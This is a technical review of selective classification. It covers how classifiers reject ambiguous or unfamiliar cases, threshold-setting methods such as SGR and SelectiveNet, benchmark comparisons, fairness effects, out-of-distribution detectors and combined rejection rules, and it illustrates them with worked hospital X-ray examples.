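$$\phi(g) = \mathbb{E}[g(X)], \qquad R(f,g) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi(g)}.$$

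| Formulation | The developer sets | The system should |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | The cost $c$ of a rejection | Minimise $\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X) + c\,(1-g(X))]$ |
| Maximum risk ("bounded improvement") | A target risk $r^*$ | Maximise $\phi(g)$ while $R(f,g) \le r^*$ |
| Minimum coverage ("bounded coverage" or "bounded abstention") | A target coverage $\omega$ | Minimise $R(f,g)$ while $\phi(g) \ge \omega$ |

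*Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (Pugnana, Perini and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the choice between a minimum coverage and a maximum risk with a bank that scores loan applications. If the bank knows how many applications its staff can review, it should set a minimum coverage. If it wants to limit costly mistakes, it should set a maximum risk and use the resulting coverage to work out how many staff it needs.

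Franc and colleagues prove that the same kind of strategy is optimal for all three formulations. The classifier chooses the label with the lowest expected loss, and the system accepts that label if the loss is below a threshold and rejects it if the loss is above. If the loss equals the threshold, the system may have to accept at random with a fixed probability. The formulations differ only in how they determine the threshold and this probability.

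Suppose the hospital wants a coverage of at least 80%. The best policy is to answer all of group A and a random half of group B, which gives 34 errors in 800 answers, or 4.25%. If the hospital instead wants a selective risk of at most 5%, the system can answer 140 of the 200 images in B, for 42 errors in 840 answers. The system needs to choose at random here only because all the images in B have the same confidence, and real scores seldom tie.

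A maximum risk of 5% applies to the average over all accepted images. Each answer for an accepted image in group B still has a 20% chance of being wrong, but the very low error rate in group A keeps the average within the limit. A hospital that wants no individual answer to have more than a 5% risk of error needs a confidence threshold of 0.95, which excludes group B.

The proof assumes that the system knows the true probabilities. If it has to estimate them, the fixed-cost rule needs estimates that are well calibrated around $1-c$, whereas a rule with a minimum coverage only needs estimates that rank the cases well.

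### Setting the threshold

To reach a minimum coverage, the developer sets the threshold at the $(1-\omega) \times 100$th percentile of the calibration scores. This requires no labels, so a hospital can repeat it on last month's X-rays before anyone has confirmed the diagnoses. The hospital needs labels only to measure the accuracy of the accepted answers.

Coverage on new cases will differ slightly from the target because the threshold depends on which cases are in the calibration set. Pugnana and colleagues found that on tasks with two labels, methods reached the exact target in only about 40% to 57% of test runs. This is roughly what chance would produce, since the percentile is as likely to be slightly too high as too low. With a tolerance of two percentage points, the best method met the target in 98% of runs.

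Holding back a calibration set leaves fewer cases for training, which is a problem when labelled data are scarce. Cross-fitting avoids this by dividing the data into several parts, training a model on all but one and scoring the part left out. Repeating this for every part gives each case a confidence score from a model that did not train on it, and the developer can then take the percentile from all the scores together.

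A maximum risk is harder to guarantee. If the developer chooses the lowest threshold at which the error rate on the calibration set is below the target, the true risk may well be higher, because the developer has tried many thresholds and kept one that looked good on these particular cases. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) corrects for this with an algorithm called Selection with Guaranteed Risk (SGR), which takes a trained classifier with a confidence score, $m$ labelled cases, a target risk $r^*$ and a permitted probability of failure $\delta$.

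SGR sorts the cases by confidence and tries the middle score as the threshold. It counts the errors among the accepted cases and computes an upper bound on the true error rate. This bound is the error rate at which the probability of seeing this few errors or fewer would be $\delta/k$. If the bound is below the target, SGR lowers the threshold to accept more cases. Otherwise, it raises the threshold. Each attempt halves the remaining range, so SGR needs $k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil$ attempts. Dividing $\delta$ by $k$ ensures that all the bounds hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$.

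Say the hospital wants a selective risk of at most 8% and allows a failure probability of 0.001. With its 1,000 X-rays, $k$ is 10. If the system accepts groups A and B, it makes 54 errors in 900 answers, or 6%, but the upper bound on the risk is about 9.5%, which is above the limit. SGR therefore accepts only group A, where the bound is about 4.7%, and coverage falls from 90% to 70%. With 10,000 X-rays in the same proportions, the bound for A and B together would be about 7%, and SGR could accept both groups.

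Strict targets need a lot of data. To guarantee a risk of 1% with the same settings, SGR would need more than 900 accepted calibration cases with no errors. Pugnana and colleagues tested SGR with several targets, the strictest being a tenth of the error rate of always choosing the most common label. At this target, the best method's actual error rate averaged about a third of the permitted rate, while the worst method's averaged nearly three times that rate. SGR returns a threshold and its bound even when the bound is above the target, which may explain some of these failures. A developer should check the bound before relying on the threshold.

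### Training the classifier and the rejector together

Everything so far works on a finished classifier. SelectiveNet and self-adaptive training instead build the rejector into the classifier.

SelectiveNet is a neural network with three outputs that share the same early layers. The first, $f(x)$, predicts the label. The second, $g(x)$, is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how far the network accepts the case. The third, $v(x)$, predicts the label again. Training minimises

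$$\alpha\left(\frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(X),Y)\,g(X)]}{\phi(g)} + \lambda\,\max(0,\ \omega - \phi(g))^2\right) + (1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}[\ell(v(X),Y)].$$

The fraction is the selective risk, and an error on a case with a low $g(x)$ adds little to it. The term with $\lambda$ penalises the network if coverage falls short of the target $\omega$. The last term trains the third output on every case, so that the shared layers don't fit only the cases the network accepts. Because $\omega$ is part of the training objective, each target coverage needs its own network.

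Self-adaptive training adds a "reject" label and lets the training targets change. For the first rounds, the target for each case is its true label. After that, the method repeatedly mixes the old target $t$ with the network's current probabilities, $t \leftarrow \gamma t + (1-\gamma)\,p(x)$, and minimises the average of

$$-\sum_k t_k \log p_k(x) - (1-t_y)\log p_{\text{reject}}(x),$$

where $t_y$ is the target's weight on the true label. Take an X-ray labelled abnormal to which the network keeps giving a 30% chance of being abnormal. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, the weight on "abnormal" falls from 1 to 0.93 after one update and to about 0.54 after ten. The weight on "reject" grows by the same amount, so the network learns to reject the images that it can't fit. The developer still sets the final threshold from held-out percentiles.

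### Comparing the methods

Researchers had usually tested these methods on a few image datasets. Pugnana and colleagues compared 18 methods on 20 image datasets and 24 tabular ones, at seven target coverages from 70% to 99%. They used the same network architecture for all methods on each dataset, and either tuned each method's settings or took them from a closely related method. To compare tasks of different difficulty, they divided the error rate on accepted cases by the error rate from always choosing the most common label. A score of 0 means no errors, and 1 means the method did no better than always choosing that label.

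| Method | Two labels, 99% coverage | Two labels, 70% coverage | More labels, 99% coverage | More labels, 70% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, average of highest probabilities | 0.485 | 0.365 | 0.182 | 0.117 |
| Single network, highest probability | 0.488 | 0.363 | 0.197 | 0.127 |
| Separate model trained to predict the classifier's loss | 0.544 | 0.529 | 0.256 | 0.256 |

The ensemble ranked first at every coverage level, but between 8 and 14 methods were statistically indistinguishable from the best. On tasks with two labels, an ensemble of ten networks was hardly better than one network with a threshold on its highest softmax probability. The separate loss model did badly partly because its classifier learned from only half the training data. On tasks with more than two labels, rejecting 30% of cases by the loss model's score did not reduce the relative error.

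Training the rejector with the classifier brought no clear benefit. SelectiveNet was significantly worse than the best methods at one or more coverages, but self-adaptive training never was. SelectiveNet no longer fell significantly behind when the researchers used its highest softmax probability instead of its acceptance output, although a version with an extra training term still did. The benchmark covers one architecture and one random split per dataset, and it includes no text, so differences could be larger elsewhere. But a developer with a working classifier should probably try a simple threshold before retraining it.

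*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) examines why even good methods fall short of perfect rejection. It measures their distance from an ideal system that rejects every wrong answer before any right one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $a$, the ideal accuracy is 100% at any coverage $\phi$ up to $a$, and $a/\phi$ at higher coverage. The hospital's classifier is right on 90.6% of images, so an ideal rejector would reach 100% accuracy at 90% coverage. The actual accuracy at that coverage is 94.0%, six points lower.

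Rabanser and Papernot trace the gap to five sources: randomness in the labels, a model too simple for the task, a score that puts cases in the wrong order, too little data, and other causes such as imperfect training and changes in the data. If the images within each hospital group are truly indistinguishable, the classifier's score already orders them as well as possible, so a different score could not close the six-point gap. A better classifier or a second view of each patient might close it.

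When the scores rank cases in the wrong order, recalibration helps little. Temperature scaling cannot change the order when there are two labels and changes it only slightly when there are more. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 labels, temperature scaling improved calibration for three different networks but left the gap almost the same. Self-adaptive training narrowed the gap slightly, and ensembles of five networks narrowed it most. Histogram binning, which replaces all the scores in a range with one value, can make matters worse because the system then has to choose at random among the tied cases.

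The same work suggests a practical test in which the developer trains a second model on the classifier's internal features to predict which of the classifier's answers are wrong. If this model identifies errors better than the confidence score does, a better ranking of cases is possible, and developing a new score may be worth the effort.

### The rule applied to the score

The way a system uses an uncertainty estimate can matter as much as the estimate itself. Maganti (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, studied a model that labels each pixel of a retinal photograph as blood vessel or background and passes uncertain pixels on for review. Maganti combined two uncertainty estimates, Monte Carlo dropout and test-time augmentation, with three rules. One rule uses the same uncertainty threshold for all photographs. Another rejects a fixed share of the pixels in each photograph.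 A third multiplies the uncertainty $u$ by the closeness of the predicted probability $p$ to 50%:

$$s = u\,(1 - 2\,|p - 0.5|).$$

For two pixels with an uncertainty of 0.05, a vessel probability of 0.52 therefore gives a score of 0.048, and a probability of 0.92 gives 0.008. The system rejects the first pixel well before the second, although their uncertainty is the same.

| Uncertainty estimate | Rule | Pixels rejected | Fall in error rate on accepted pixels |
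|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo dropout | Same threshold for all | 33.4% | 26.5% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Fixed share per photograph | 25.0% | 42.4% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | Weighted by closeness to 50% | 10.9% | 48.8% |
| Test-time augmentation | Same threshold for all | 13.2% | 55.1% |
| Test-time augmentation | Fixed share per photograph | 25.0% | 79.5% |
| Test-time augmentation | Weighted by closeness to 50% | 12.1% | 55.1% |

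With dropout, the weighted rule removed nearly twice as much error as the single threshold while rejecting a third as many pixels. With test-time augmentation, the choice between these two rules made almost no difference. The 79.5% in the table is hard to compare with the other test-time augmentation results because the rule that produced it rejected about twice as many pixels.

The weighted rule uses the predicted probability, which the dropout uncertainty leaves out, so its advantage may come from the extra information. The natural comparison is a threshold on the probability alone, which is Chow's rule for two labels, but the six combinations do not include it. The test set also had only 20 photographs, and Maganti chose the thresholds on four other photographs. Still, a developer who had tested dropout with only the first rule would have badly underestimated how well dropout could perform.

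### When a stricter threshold backfires

Raising the threshold usually makes the accepted answers more accurate. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) states that their accuracy never falls as the threshold rises if and only if the answers rejected at each step are on average no more accurate than those that remain. This condition can hold for a whole population and fail for a group within it.

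*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) tests for such failures in five datasets in which models rely on misleading clues. One contains chest X-rays of patients who might have fluid around a lung. Doctors often treat this condition with a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then fails on patients who have fluid but no tube, whom doctors may not have diagnosed yet.

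Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the system rejected more cases, but the group with the lowest initial accuracy gained little accuracy or lost some. On a task of judging hair colour from photographs, this group's accuracy fell. On three datasets, including the X-rays, it rose at some thresholds and fell at others. The task in the last dataset was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. When the system rejected half of all cases, accuracy rose from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second-worst.

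Rejecting low-confidence cases can lower a model's accuracy on a group when many of its errors there are confident. Suppose a model is right on 40 of 100 patients in a group and wrong on 60, and is highly confident in 10 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones. If the system keeps only the high-confidence answers, accuracy drops from 40% to 29%. Jones and colleagues prove that for a broad family of symmetric confidence distributions, raising the confidence threshold increases accuracy if it starts at 50% or more and reduces it if it starts below 50%.

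Even when every group gains, the gap between them can widen. Jones and colleagues compared each system with a hypothetical one that gives the same numbers of right and wrong answers but picks them without regard to group. The real systems did substantially worse on the worst group. They proved that a real system does worse on that group at every threshold when two groups' confidence distributions have the same shape, from a common family that includes the normal distribution, and one is shifted towards errors.

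On the hair-colour task, a stricter threshold for the disadvantaged group would have lowered that group's accuracy further. Jones and colleagues instead changed the training. They used group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the average loss of whichever group currently has the highest, rather than the average over everyone. With models trained this way, the worst group's accuracy rose consistently as the system rejected more cases. It rose about as fast as in the imaginary system, though small gaps remained on two datasets.

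Group DRO requires a group label for every training case, which hospitals may not have. It also equalises accuracy but not rejection rates, so the system may still reject some groups far more often. Pugnana and colleagues examined a related problem, the rejection of rare labels, and found that only two of the 18 methods avoided rejecting them disproportionately. Both set a lower and an upper limit on the rare label's score and reject the cases that fall between them.

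A threshold can also stop working over time. If group C grows from 100 to 250 images in 1,000 and group A shrinks to match, the threshold of 0.70 sends 250 images for review, and the hospital soon notices the extra work. But if a new scanner lowers the classifier's accuracy on group B from 80% to 65% while its confidence stays at 0.80, coverage is still 90% and errors on accepted images rise from 54 to 84. Staff who check only the rejected images won't see this, so the hospital should also have someone check a random sample of the accepted ones.

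Moving the threshold may not be enough to fix such a system. Doku tested confidence scores on film ratings, using earlier ratings for training and later ones for testing. With a score based on the number of past observations, raising the threshold lowered accuracy at three steps, which was no better than rejecting at random. A large number of old ratings shows little about tastes that have since changed. Scores based on disagreement within an ensemble or the age of the data reduced the number of such steps to one or two.

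A change in the data does not always ruin the order of the scores. On photographs from two other retinal collections, Maganti's model labelled vessels less accurately, but its uncertainty identified errors nearly as well as before. But when Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on artificially corrupted photographs and on tissue images from a different hospital, the gap from ideal rejection grew and the classifiers made more confident errors.

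Pugnana and colleagues tested the most extreme change by replacing the test images with random coloured dots. A good rejector should refuse all of them, but no method did so on all 20 image datasets. On one dataset of tissue images, most methods accepted nearly everything. The best method used the entropy of an ensemble's predictions. It still accepted 22% of the random images on average, and on ordinary images it had been significantly worse than the leading methods at one or more coverages.

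## Rejecting cases unlike the training data

An image of random dots has no correct label, but a classifier may still accept it because its confidence compares only the labels it was trained on. Suppose an X-ray has a 90% chance of showing a disease missing from the training data, a 9% chance of pneumonia and a 1% chance of heart failure. A classifier trained only on pneumonia and heart failure divides all the probability between them, so even if it has learned perfectly, it gives pneumonia 0.09/0.10, or 90%. *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection* (Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues, 2023) proves that sometimes no threshold on the highest probability rejects the right cases. In the paper's example, all the training labels are equally likely in every case, so the highest probability is the same whether the chance of a label missing from the training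 data is 1% or 99%.

A neural network can become more confident when it extrapolates beyond its training data. Its last layer computes raw scores from a list of numbers called features, and the scores grow roughly in proportion to the features. Raw scores of 2 for abnormal and 0 for normal give a probability of 0.88 that the image is abnormal. If an unusual image has features five times as large, the scores become 10 and 0 and the probability exceeds 0.9999. Ambiguity rejection therefore accepts the image, although the classifier may never have seen anything similar.

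### Novelty as variance

Hendrickx and colleagues separate novelty from ambiguity by splitting the expected squared error on a case $x$ into three parts:

$$\underbrace{\text{Var}(Y \mid x)}_{\text{noise}} + \underbrace{\left(\mathbb{E}_D[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid x]\right)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\text{Var}_D(f(x))}_{\text{variance}}.$$

Here $D$ is the training set, and the averages over $D$ include all the training sets the developer might have collected. Noise is the aleatoric part. Bias is the error that remains after averaging the models from all those training sets. Variance measures how much the prediction depends on which training set the developer got. Hendrickx and colleagues assign high noise or bias to ambiguity rejection and high variance to novelty rejection.

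Suppose a child's X-ray is certainly abnormal, and half of the possible adult training sets produce a model that gives "abnormal" a probability of 1, while the other half produce one that gives it 0. The variance is 0.25, but the hospital has only one of these models, and its output shows no uncertainty. The squared bias is also 0.25, because the average prediction is 0.5 and the truth is 1. A case far from the training data can evidently qualify for both kinds of rejection, although Hendrickx and colleagues describe them as mutually exclusive.

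Such gaps can arise because a disease is absent from the training set or too rare for the model to learn. A sensor can break in more ways than anyone can record in advance. New kinds of cases can also appear after training, and some people construct inputs to mislead the model. An ensemble can estimate only part of the variance, because its members usually share one training set. Most novelty detectors therefore measure how far a case lies from the training data.

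### Measuring unfamiliarity

Researchers usually call novel cases "out-of-distribution" (OOD). A developer can set any detector's threshold without OOD cases by scoring held-out familiar cases and rejecting any case that looks less familiar than 95% of them. The system will then wrongly reject about 5% of familiar cases, but the developer won't know from this how many OOD cases it will accept.

Density estimation fits a probability distribution to the training inputs and rejects cases where the density is low. Ruggieri and Pugnana list several models, from Gaussian mixtures to deep networks. One variant fits a density for each class and uses the highest, so a case must resemble at least one known class to be accepted.

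Deep density models can fail badly on images. Some models trained on the animals and vehicles of CIFAR-10 assign higher density to photographs of house numbers than to CIFAR-10's own test images. A case can have high density and still be atypical. If an image has 10,000 pixels and each varies independently around grey with a standard deviation of 1, nearly all images lie about 100 away from plain grey. Plain grey has the highest density, but the model would practically never generate it. Rejecting unusually high densities as well as low ones would catch the grey image, but not an image unlike the training data whose density falls in the normal range.

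One-class models learn a boundary around the training cases without estimating their density. The simplest boundary is the smallest sphere that contains a given share of those cases, such as 95%, and the developer sets the threshold by choosing that share. But if a hospital's two scanners produce separate clusters of images, a single sphere also covers the empty space between them. A more flexible boundary can follow both clusters, but deciding how tightly it should fit is hard without novel examples.

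The local outlier factor (LOF) compares a case's surroundings with those of its neighbours. Let $\rho(x)$ be 1 divided by the average distance from $x$ to its $k$ nearest training cases, $N_k(x)$. Apart from some smoothing of very short distances, the score is

$$\text{LOF}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{o \in N_k(x)} \frac{\rho(o)}{\rho(x)}.$$

The local outlier factor (LOF) compares a case's distance from its neighbours with their distances from their own neighbours. If the neighbours are one unit from theirs, a case three units away scores about 3. A score near 1 means that the case fits in. The developer can reject cases that score above the 95th percentile of the scores on held-out cases. Because the comparison is local, LOF works when clusters differ in density, but it can also give high scores to harmless differences. If one scanner's images lie only 0.1 units apart, a new image 0.5 units away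 scores about 5, whereas an image 3 units from a cluster with a spacing of 2 scores only 1.5.

Distances between raw pixels say little about what an image shows, so many detectors measure distance between a network's features instead. The Mahalanobis distance allows for how much each feature normally varies. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*, describe a recent version that first scales the feature vector to length 1, giving $\phi(x)$, and then computes

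$$d_c(x) = (\phi(x) - \mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x) - \mu_c)$$

for every class $c$, where $\mu_c$ is the average training vector of that class and $\Sigma$ the covariance that all classes share. The distance to the nearest class is the novelty score. For uncorrelated features, a difference of 0.5 adds 0.25 to the score if the feature's standard deviation is 1, and 25 if it is 0.1.

The network learned its features to separate the known labels, so they may not capture what makes a new case different. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (Xia and Bouganis, 2022) tests a detector that measures how far an image's features lie outside the directions in which the training features mostly vary. The detector did well on random noise but worse than guessing on frames from colonoscopy videos, because it scored most of them as more familiar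 than the everyday photographs in the test set.

The detectors that need the least computation use the network's outputs. The highest softmax probability is the usual baseline. The energy score, $\log\sum_k e^{z_k}$, retains the overall size of the raw scores $z_k$, which softmax discards. Raw scores of 2 and 0 give the same probabilities as 12 and 10, but the energy scores are 2.1 and 12.1. With this sign convention, a low energy score suggests a novel case. The score fails when a strange image, such as the extrapolated X-ray above, produces large raw scores, and it can be worse than softmax at finding errors on familiar cases.

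### A sleep classifier trained on adults

Sleep staging divides a night's recording of brain waves and other signals into short segments and labels each with a stage of sleep. *A reject option for automated sleep stage scoring*, by Van der Plas, Meert and Davis, adds an LOF rejector to a classifier trained only on adults. Children's brain waves have a higher amplitude and a slower dominant rhythm, according to *Pediatric Automatic Sleep Staging* (2021). Hendrickx and colleagues report that the classifier was right on 77.7% of the adult data and 66.8% of the children's, and that the rejector removed the predictions for most children.

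This is good evidence that LOF can recognise an unfamiliar population, but weaker evidence that rejecting it was worthwhile. The classifier correctly labelled about two thirds of the segments from children, so rejecting 1,000 of them would prevent 332 errors and discard 668 correct answers. By Chow's rule, that is worthwhile only if a rejection is less than about a third as harmful as an error. This may well be true in a hospital where a technician can score the recording by hand.

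If the staff know that the training data contain only adults, checking the patient's age is simpler and more reliable than using LOF. The rejector is most useful when the staff don't know what the training data contain, which is common when a hospital buys a finished model. Van der Plas and colleagues also suggest using it to find populations missing from the training set. If most rejected recordings come from children, the developer knows to collect more recordings from children.

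### When novel cases resemble familiar ones

The benchmarks mainly use two measures. AUROC is the chance that a detector rates a random familiar case as more familiar than a random novel one, so guessing gives 50%. FPR95 is the share of novel cases that a detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of familiar ones.

Researchers also distinguish near and far novelty. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels, *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* (2026) follows the common benchmark OpenOOD, in which the near sets are SSB-hard and NINCO and the far sets include close-ups of textures. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) tested 18 detectors, alone and combined with an extra signal, on three standard networks. One combination reached an AUROC of 78% to 80% on near sets and 91% to 94% on far ones. On one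 of the networks, this combination accepted 69% of near images and 34% of far ones at the usual threshold.

The ranking of detectors can change too. Xia and Bouganis trained a network on 200 ImageNet classes and tested it on other ImageNet classes of similar appearance, on textures and on random noise. The table gives the AUROC when only the photographs that the network labelled correctly count as familiar. ViM combines the energy score with the feature-based detector that failed on colonoscopy.

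| Detector | Similar classes | Textures | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 85.6% | 92.9% | 89.3% |
| Energy | 82.0% | 95.4% | 94.9% |
| ViM | 78.9% | 98.5% | 99.8% |

The methods' ranking on similar classes is the exact reverse of their ranking on textures and noise. A developer who relied on an average over many far sets would therefore choose ViM, even if they needed to detect new classes similar to the training classes. *RankOOD* (2025) ranks 34 methods separately on near and far sets. G-ODIN, which changes how a network computes its confidence during training, came last on near sets for all three training collections.

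In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) created an even harder test by collecting 655 mislabelled images from ImageNet's validation set that belong to none of its 1,000 classes, such as a small freshwater fish labelled "electric ray". The test is harder because these images went through the same collection process as the familiar ones. Foreign images in other benchmarks often come from different sources, so a detector can succeed by noticing a difference in style.

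Among combinations of eight classifiers with 21 detectors, the best still accepted 64.4% of the novel images at the usual threshold. With ResNet-50, an older network, even the best detector accepted 80.2%. For the strongest classifiers, FPR95 was 3.8 times as high as on NINCO, itself a near set. The images are probably harder to reject than most novel images in practice, since people had already mistaken them for known classes.

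Detectors from the Mahalanobis family came first on six of the eight classifiers, so feature distances can outperform softmax on near cases. Most of these classifiers were trained on much more data than Xia and Bouganis's network, and the best versions of the distance were newer. The choice of network seems to matter at least as much as the choice of detector. On the two networks whose margins Rozumnyi and colleagues discuss, the best detector beat the runner-up by only two to three points.

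Some published gains come from tuning a detector on foreign images. Lee and Kang fitted a linear detector to the features of CIFAR-100 classifiers using half of one foreign dataset, and it reached an AUROC of 94.5% on the other half. When they fitted it on the other foreign datasets instead, it reached only 74.7%, so it had mostly learned to recognise a particular dataset. A simple score based on the distance to the nearest class and the spread of the distances to all classes reached 80.8% without using any foreign images. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did no harm, but more extensive tuning needs a test on a source not used for fitting.

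Results on photographs may not carry over to other kinds of data at all. *MOOD* (2026) tested detectors on predictions of material properties in 264 settings. Every detector that did not use labelled examples of novel cases had a median AUROC within one percentage point of guessing.

### Rejecting for both reasons at once

Pugnana and colleagues suggest adding novelty rejection to the ambiguity methods that failed on unfamiliar images. But a better novelty detector can make the whole system worse. Xia and Bouganis found that the energy score was slightly better than softmax at detecting novel images on average, but worse at separating the network's right answers from its errors on familiar images, with an AUROC of 82% compared with 90% for softmax. The energy score was better at detecting novelty partly because it gave higher familiarity ratings to familiar images that the network got wrong.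 The system should reject those images too, because its answers to them are wrong.

An obvious solution is to set one threshold for ambiguity and another for novelty, and reject a case that fails either. This can be suboptimal, as the costs show. Let $r(x)$ be the classifier's chance of error if the case is familiar, and let $g(x) = p_{\text{novel}}(x)/p_{\text{familiar}}(x)$ show how much more common such a case is among novel cases than among familiar ones. An error costs 1, rejecting a familiar case costs $c$, and answering a novel case costs $b$ more than rejecting it. If a share $\pi$ of all cases is novel, the cheapest policy is to reject when

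$$r(x) + b\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,g(x) > c.$$

*Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection* (Franc, Prusa and Paplham, 2023) derives this rule. The novelty term disappears when $\pi$ is zero, leaving Chow's rule. Suppose a hospital's classifier was trained only on adults, 10% of patients are children, $b$ is 1 and $c$ is 0.25.

| X-ray | $r(x)$ | $g(x)$ | Combined score | Best action |
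|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blurred, clearly an adult | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 | Answer |
| Sharp, possibly a child | 0.02 | 1.8 | 0.22 | Answer |
| Blurred, possibly a child | 0.20 | 1.8 | 0.40 | Reject |

If two separate thresholds accept the top two X-rays, they must also accept the bottom one, because neither of its values is higher than one already accepted. In a small test on synthetic data, Franc and colleagues required their system to accept at least 70% of familiar cases and at most 20% of novel ones. The error rate on accepted familiar cases was 15.7% with a novelty score alone and 13.3% with the combined score. A score based only on the chance of error could not meet these limits.

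Xia and Bouganis had earlier proposed a different combination, which they call Softmax Information Retaining Combination (SIRC). It takes a softmax confidence $S_1$, whose highest possible value is 1, and a feature-based familiarity score $S_2$, and computes

$$C = -(1 - S_1)\left(1 + e^{-(S_2 - a)/\sigma}\right), \qquad a = \mu - 3\sigma,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $S_2$ on familiar data. The system rejects cases with a low $C$. When $S_2$ is at its mean, the last factor is 1.05 and softmax decides almost alone. When $S_2$ is five standard deviations below the mean, the factor is 8.4, and a confidence of 0.90 counts for no more than a confidence of 0.20 on a typical case. However, a confidence of 0.999 still counts as 0.992, so SIRC can miss the most confident errors unless the features are extremely unusual.

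Franc, Paplham and Prusa (2024), in *SCOD*, prove that SIRC is not optimal even when both of its scores are perfect, while a weighted sum is. They minimise a weighted average of the selective risk on familiar cases and the share of novel cases accepted, with weights $1-\alpha$ and $\alpha$, while accepting at least a share $t$ of familiar cases. The best score is

$$s(x) = r(x) + \frac{\alpha\,t}{1-\alpha}\,g(x),$$

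and the system rejects cases above a single threshold. This version doesn't require the share of novel cases, which a hospital would rarely know and which may change.

Narasimhan and colleagues derive the same kind of sum for a system that may reject only a limited share of all cases, then replace the unknown true values with existing scores. Using the same two scores as SIRC on CIFAR-100, they compared the average penalty over a range of rejection rates, counting an accepted novel image three times as much as an error. The sum reduced the penalty from 0.270 to 0.204 on house numbers but raised it from 0.355 to 0.461 on textures, where softmax alone reached 0.350.

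The sum gives the novelty score more influence, which helps when that score is good and hurts when it is misleading. SIRC falls back on softmax when the novelty score does not indicate an unusual input. On colonoscopy frames, where the feature-based detector was worse than guessing, adding it to the energy score in ViM raised FPR95 by about 30 percentage points. Adding it to a softmax-based score through SIRC raised FPR95 by less than one point. A developer who cannot test the novelty score on realistic novel cases may reasonably prefer SIRC, despite the proof.

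Estimating $g(x)$ is the hard part. Franc and colleagues prove in *SCOD* that no algorithm can learn a nearly optimal rule from familiar data alone for every possible kind of novelty. Different kinds of novel cases call for different rejections, and nothing in the training set shows which kind will arrive. Detectors that use only familiar data must therefore assume something about where novel cases lie, for instance that they are far from every class in feature space.

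Both groups of researchers propose collecting unlabelled cases from actual use, some familiar and some novel. To estimate $g(x)$, the developer trains a second model to distinguish these cases from the original training cases, then corrects the model's output for the familiar cases among them. When Narasimhan and colleagues drew the novel training images from the same collection as the test images, their version of this method had the lowest loss on five of seven collections. When the two sets of images came from different collections, it often did worse than their method that used only familiar data. A hospital would probably need to collect cases again when its scanners or patients change.

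Combining the scores also hides the reason for a rejection. A blurred X-ray calls for another image, while repeated rejections of children's X-rays call for new training data. It is therefore worth recording both scores, although Xia and Bouganis argue that the reason doesn't matter as long as the system should reject the case either way.

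## Choosing between models for each case

Rejection leaves a case undecided even when another model could have labelled it correctly. Models trained on different data or in different ways tend to make different mistakes, so a model with lower overall accuracy may still be the best choice for some X-rays. Dynamic model selection estimates which model is best for each new case.

### Building a pool and finding the region

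The developer first trains a pool of different models. Cruz, Sabourin and Cavalcanti, in *Dynamic Classifier Selection*, list six ways to make the models differ: random starting points, settings, architectures, kinds of model, training sets and input features. They recommend the last three. A common technique is bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the training cases, drawn with replacement. The individual models can be weak. In one example, two linear classifiers are each right on only half of all cases, but on opposite halves, so choosing the right classifier for each case would always give the correct answer.

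The developer also sets aside labelled cases as a selection set, runs every model on them and records which answers were right. For each new case, the system finds the region of competence, which is the most similar part of the selection set, usually the $k$ nearest cases. Alternatively, the developer can divide the selection set into clusters in advance and record the best model for each. That makes the choice faster, but the results depend heavily on the number of clusters. The system can also compare cases by the models' answers, so that two X-rays count as neighbours if the pool labels them in the same way, but it then has to run the whole pool on every new case.

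The selection set deserves at least as much care as the pool of models. In a case study by Cruz and colleagues, the size of the selection set affected accuracy more than the number of models did, and wrong labels in the set caused errors on similar new cases.

### Seven neighbours

Suppose a hospital has four models and a new X-ray. The table lists the seven X-rays in the selection set nearest to the new one, nearest first. A tick means that the model labelled that X-ray correctly.

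| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Right | Answer for the new X-ray |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True label | abn. | norm. | abn. | norm. | norm. | abn. | norm. | | unknown |
| Model 1 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | 5 | abnormal |
| Model 2 | – | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | 6 | normal |
| Model 3 | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | 5 | abnormal |
| Model 4 | – | ✓ | – | – | ✓ | – | ✓ | 3 | normal |

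Overall local accuracy (OLA) computes the share of neighbours that each model $f_i$ labelled correctly,

$$\hat a_i(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in N_k(x)} \mathbf{1}[f_i(x_j) = y_j],$$

and uses the answer of the model with the highest share. Here that is model 2, with 6/7, so the system answers "normal". Local class accuracy counts only the neighbours to which a model gave the same label as it now gives the new case. Model 2 called five neighbours normal and was right about four of them, or 80%. Models 1 and 3 each called three neighbours abnormal and were right about two, or 67%. The system again chooses model 2.

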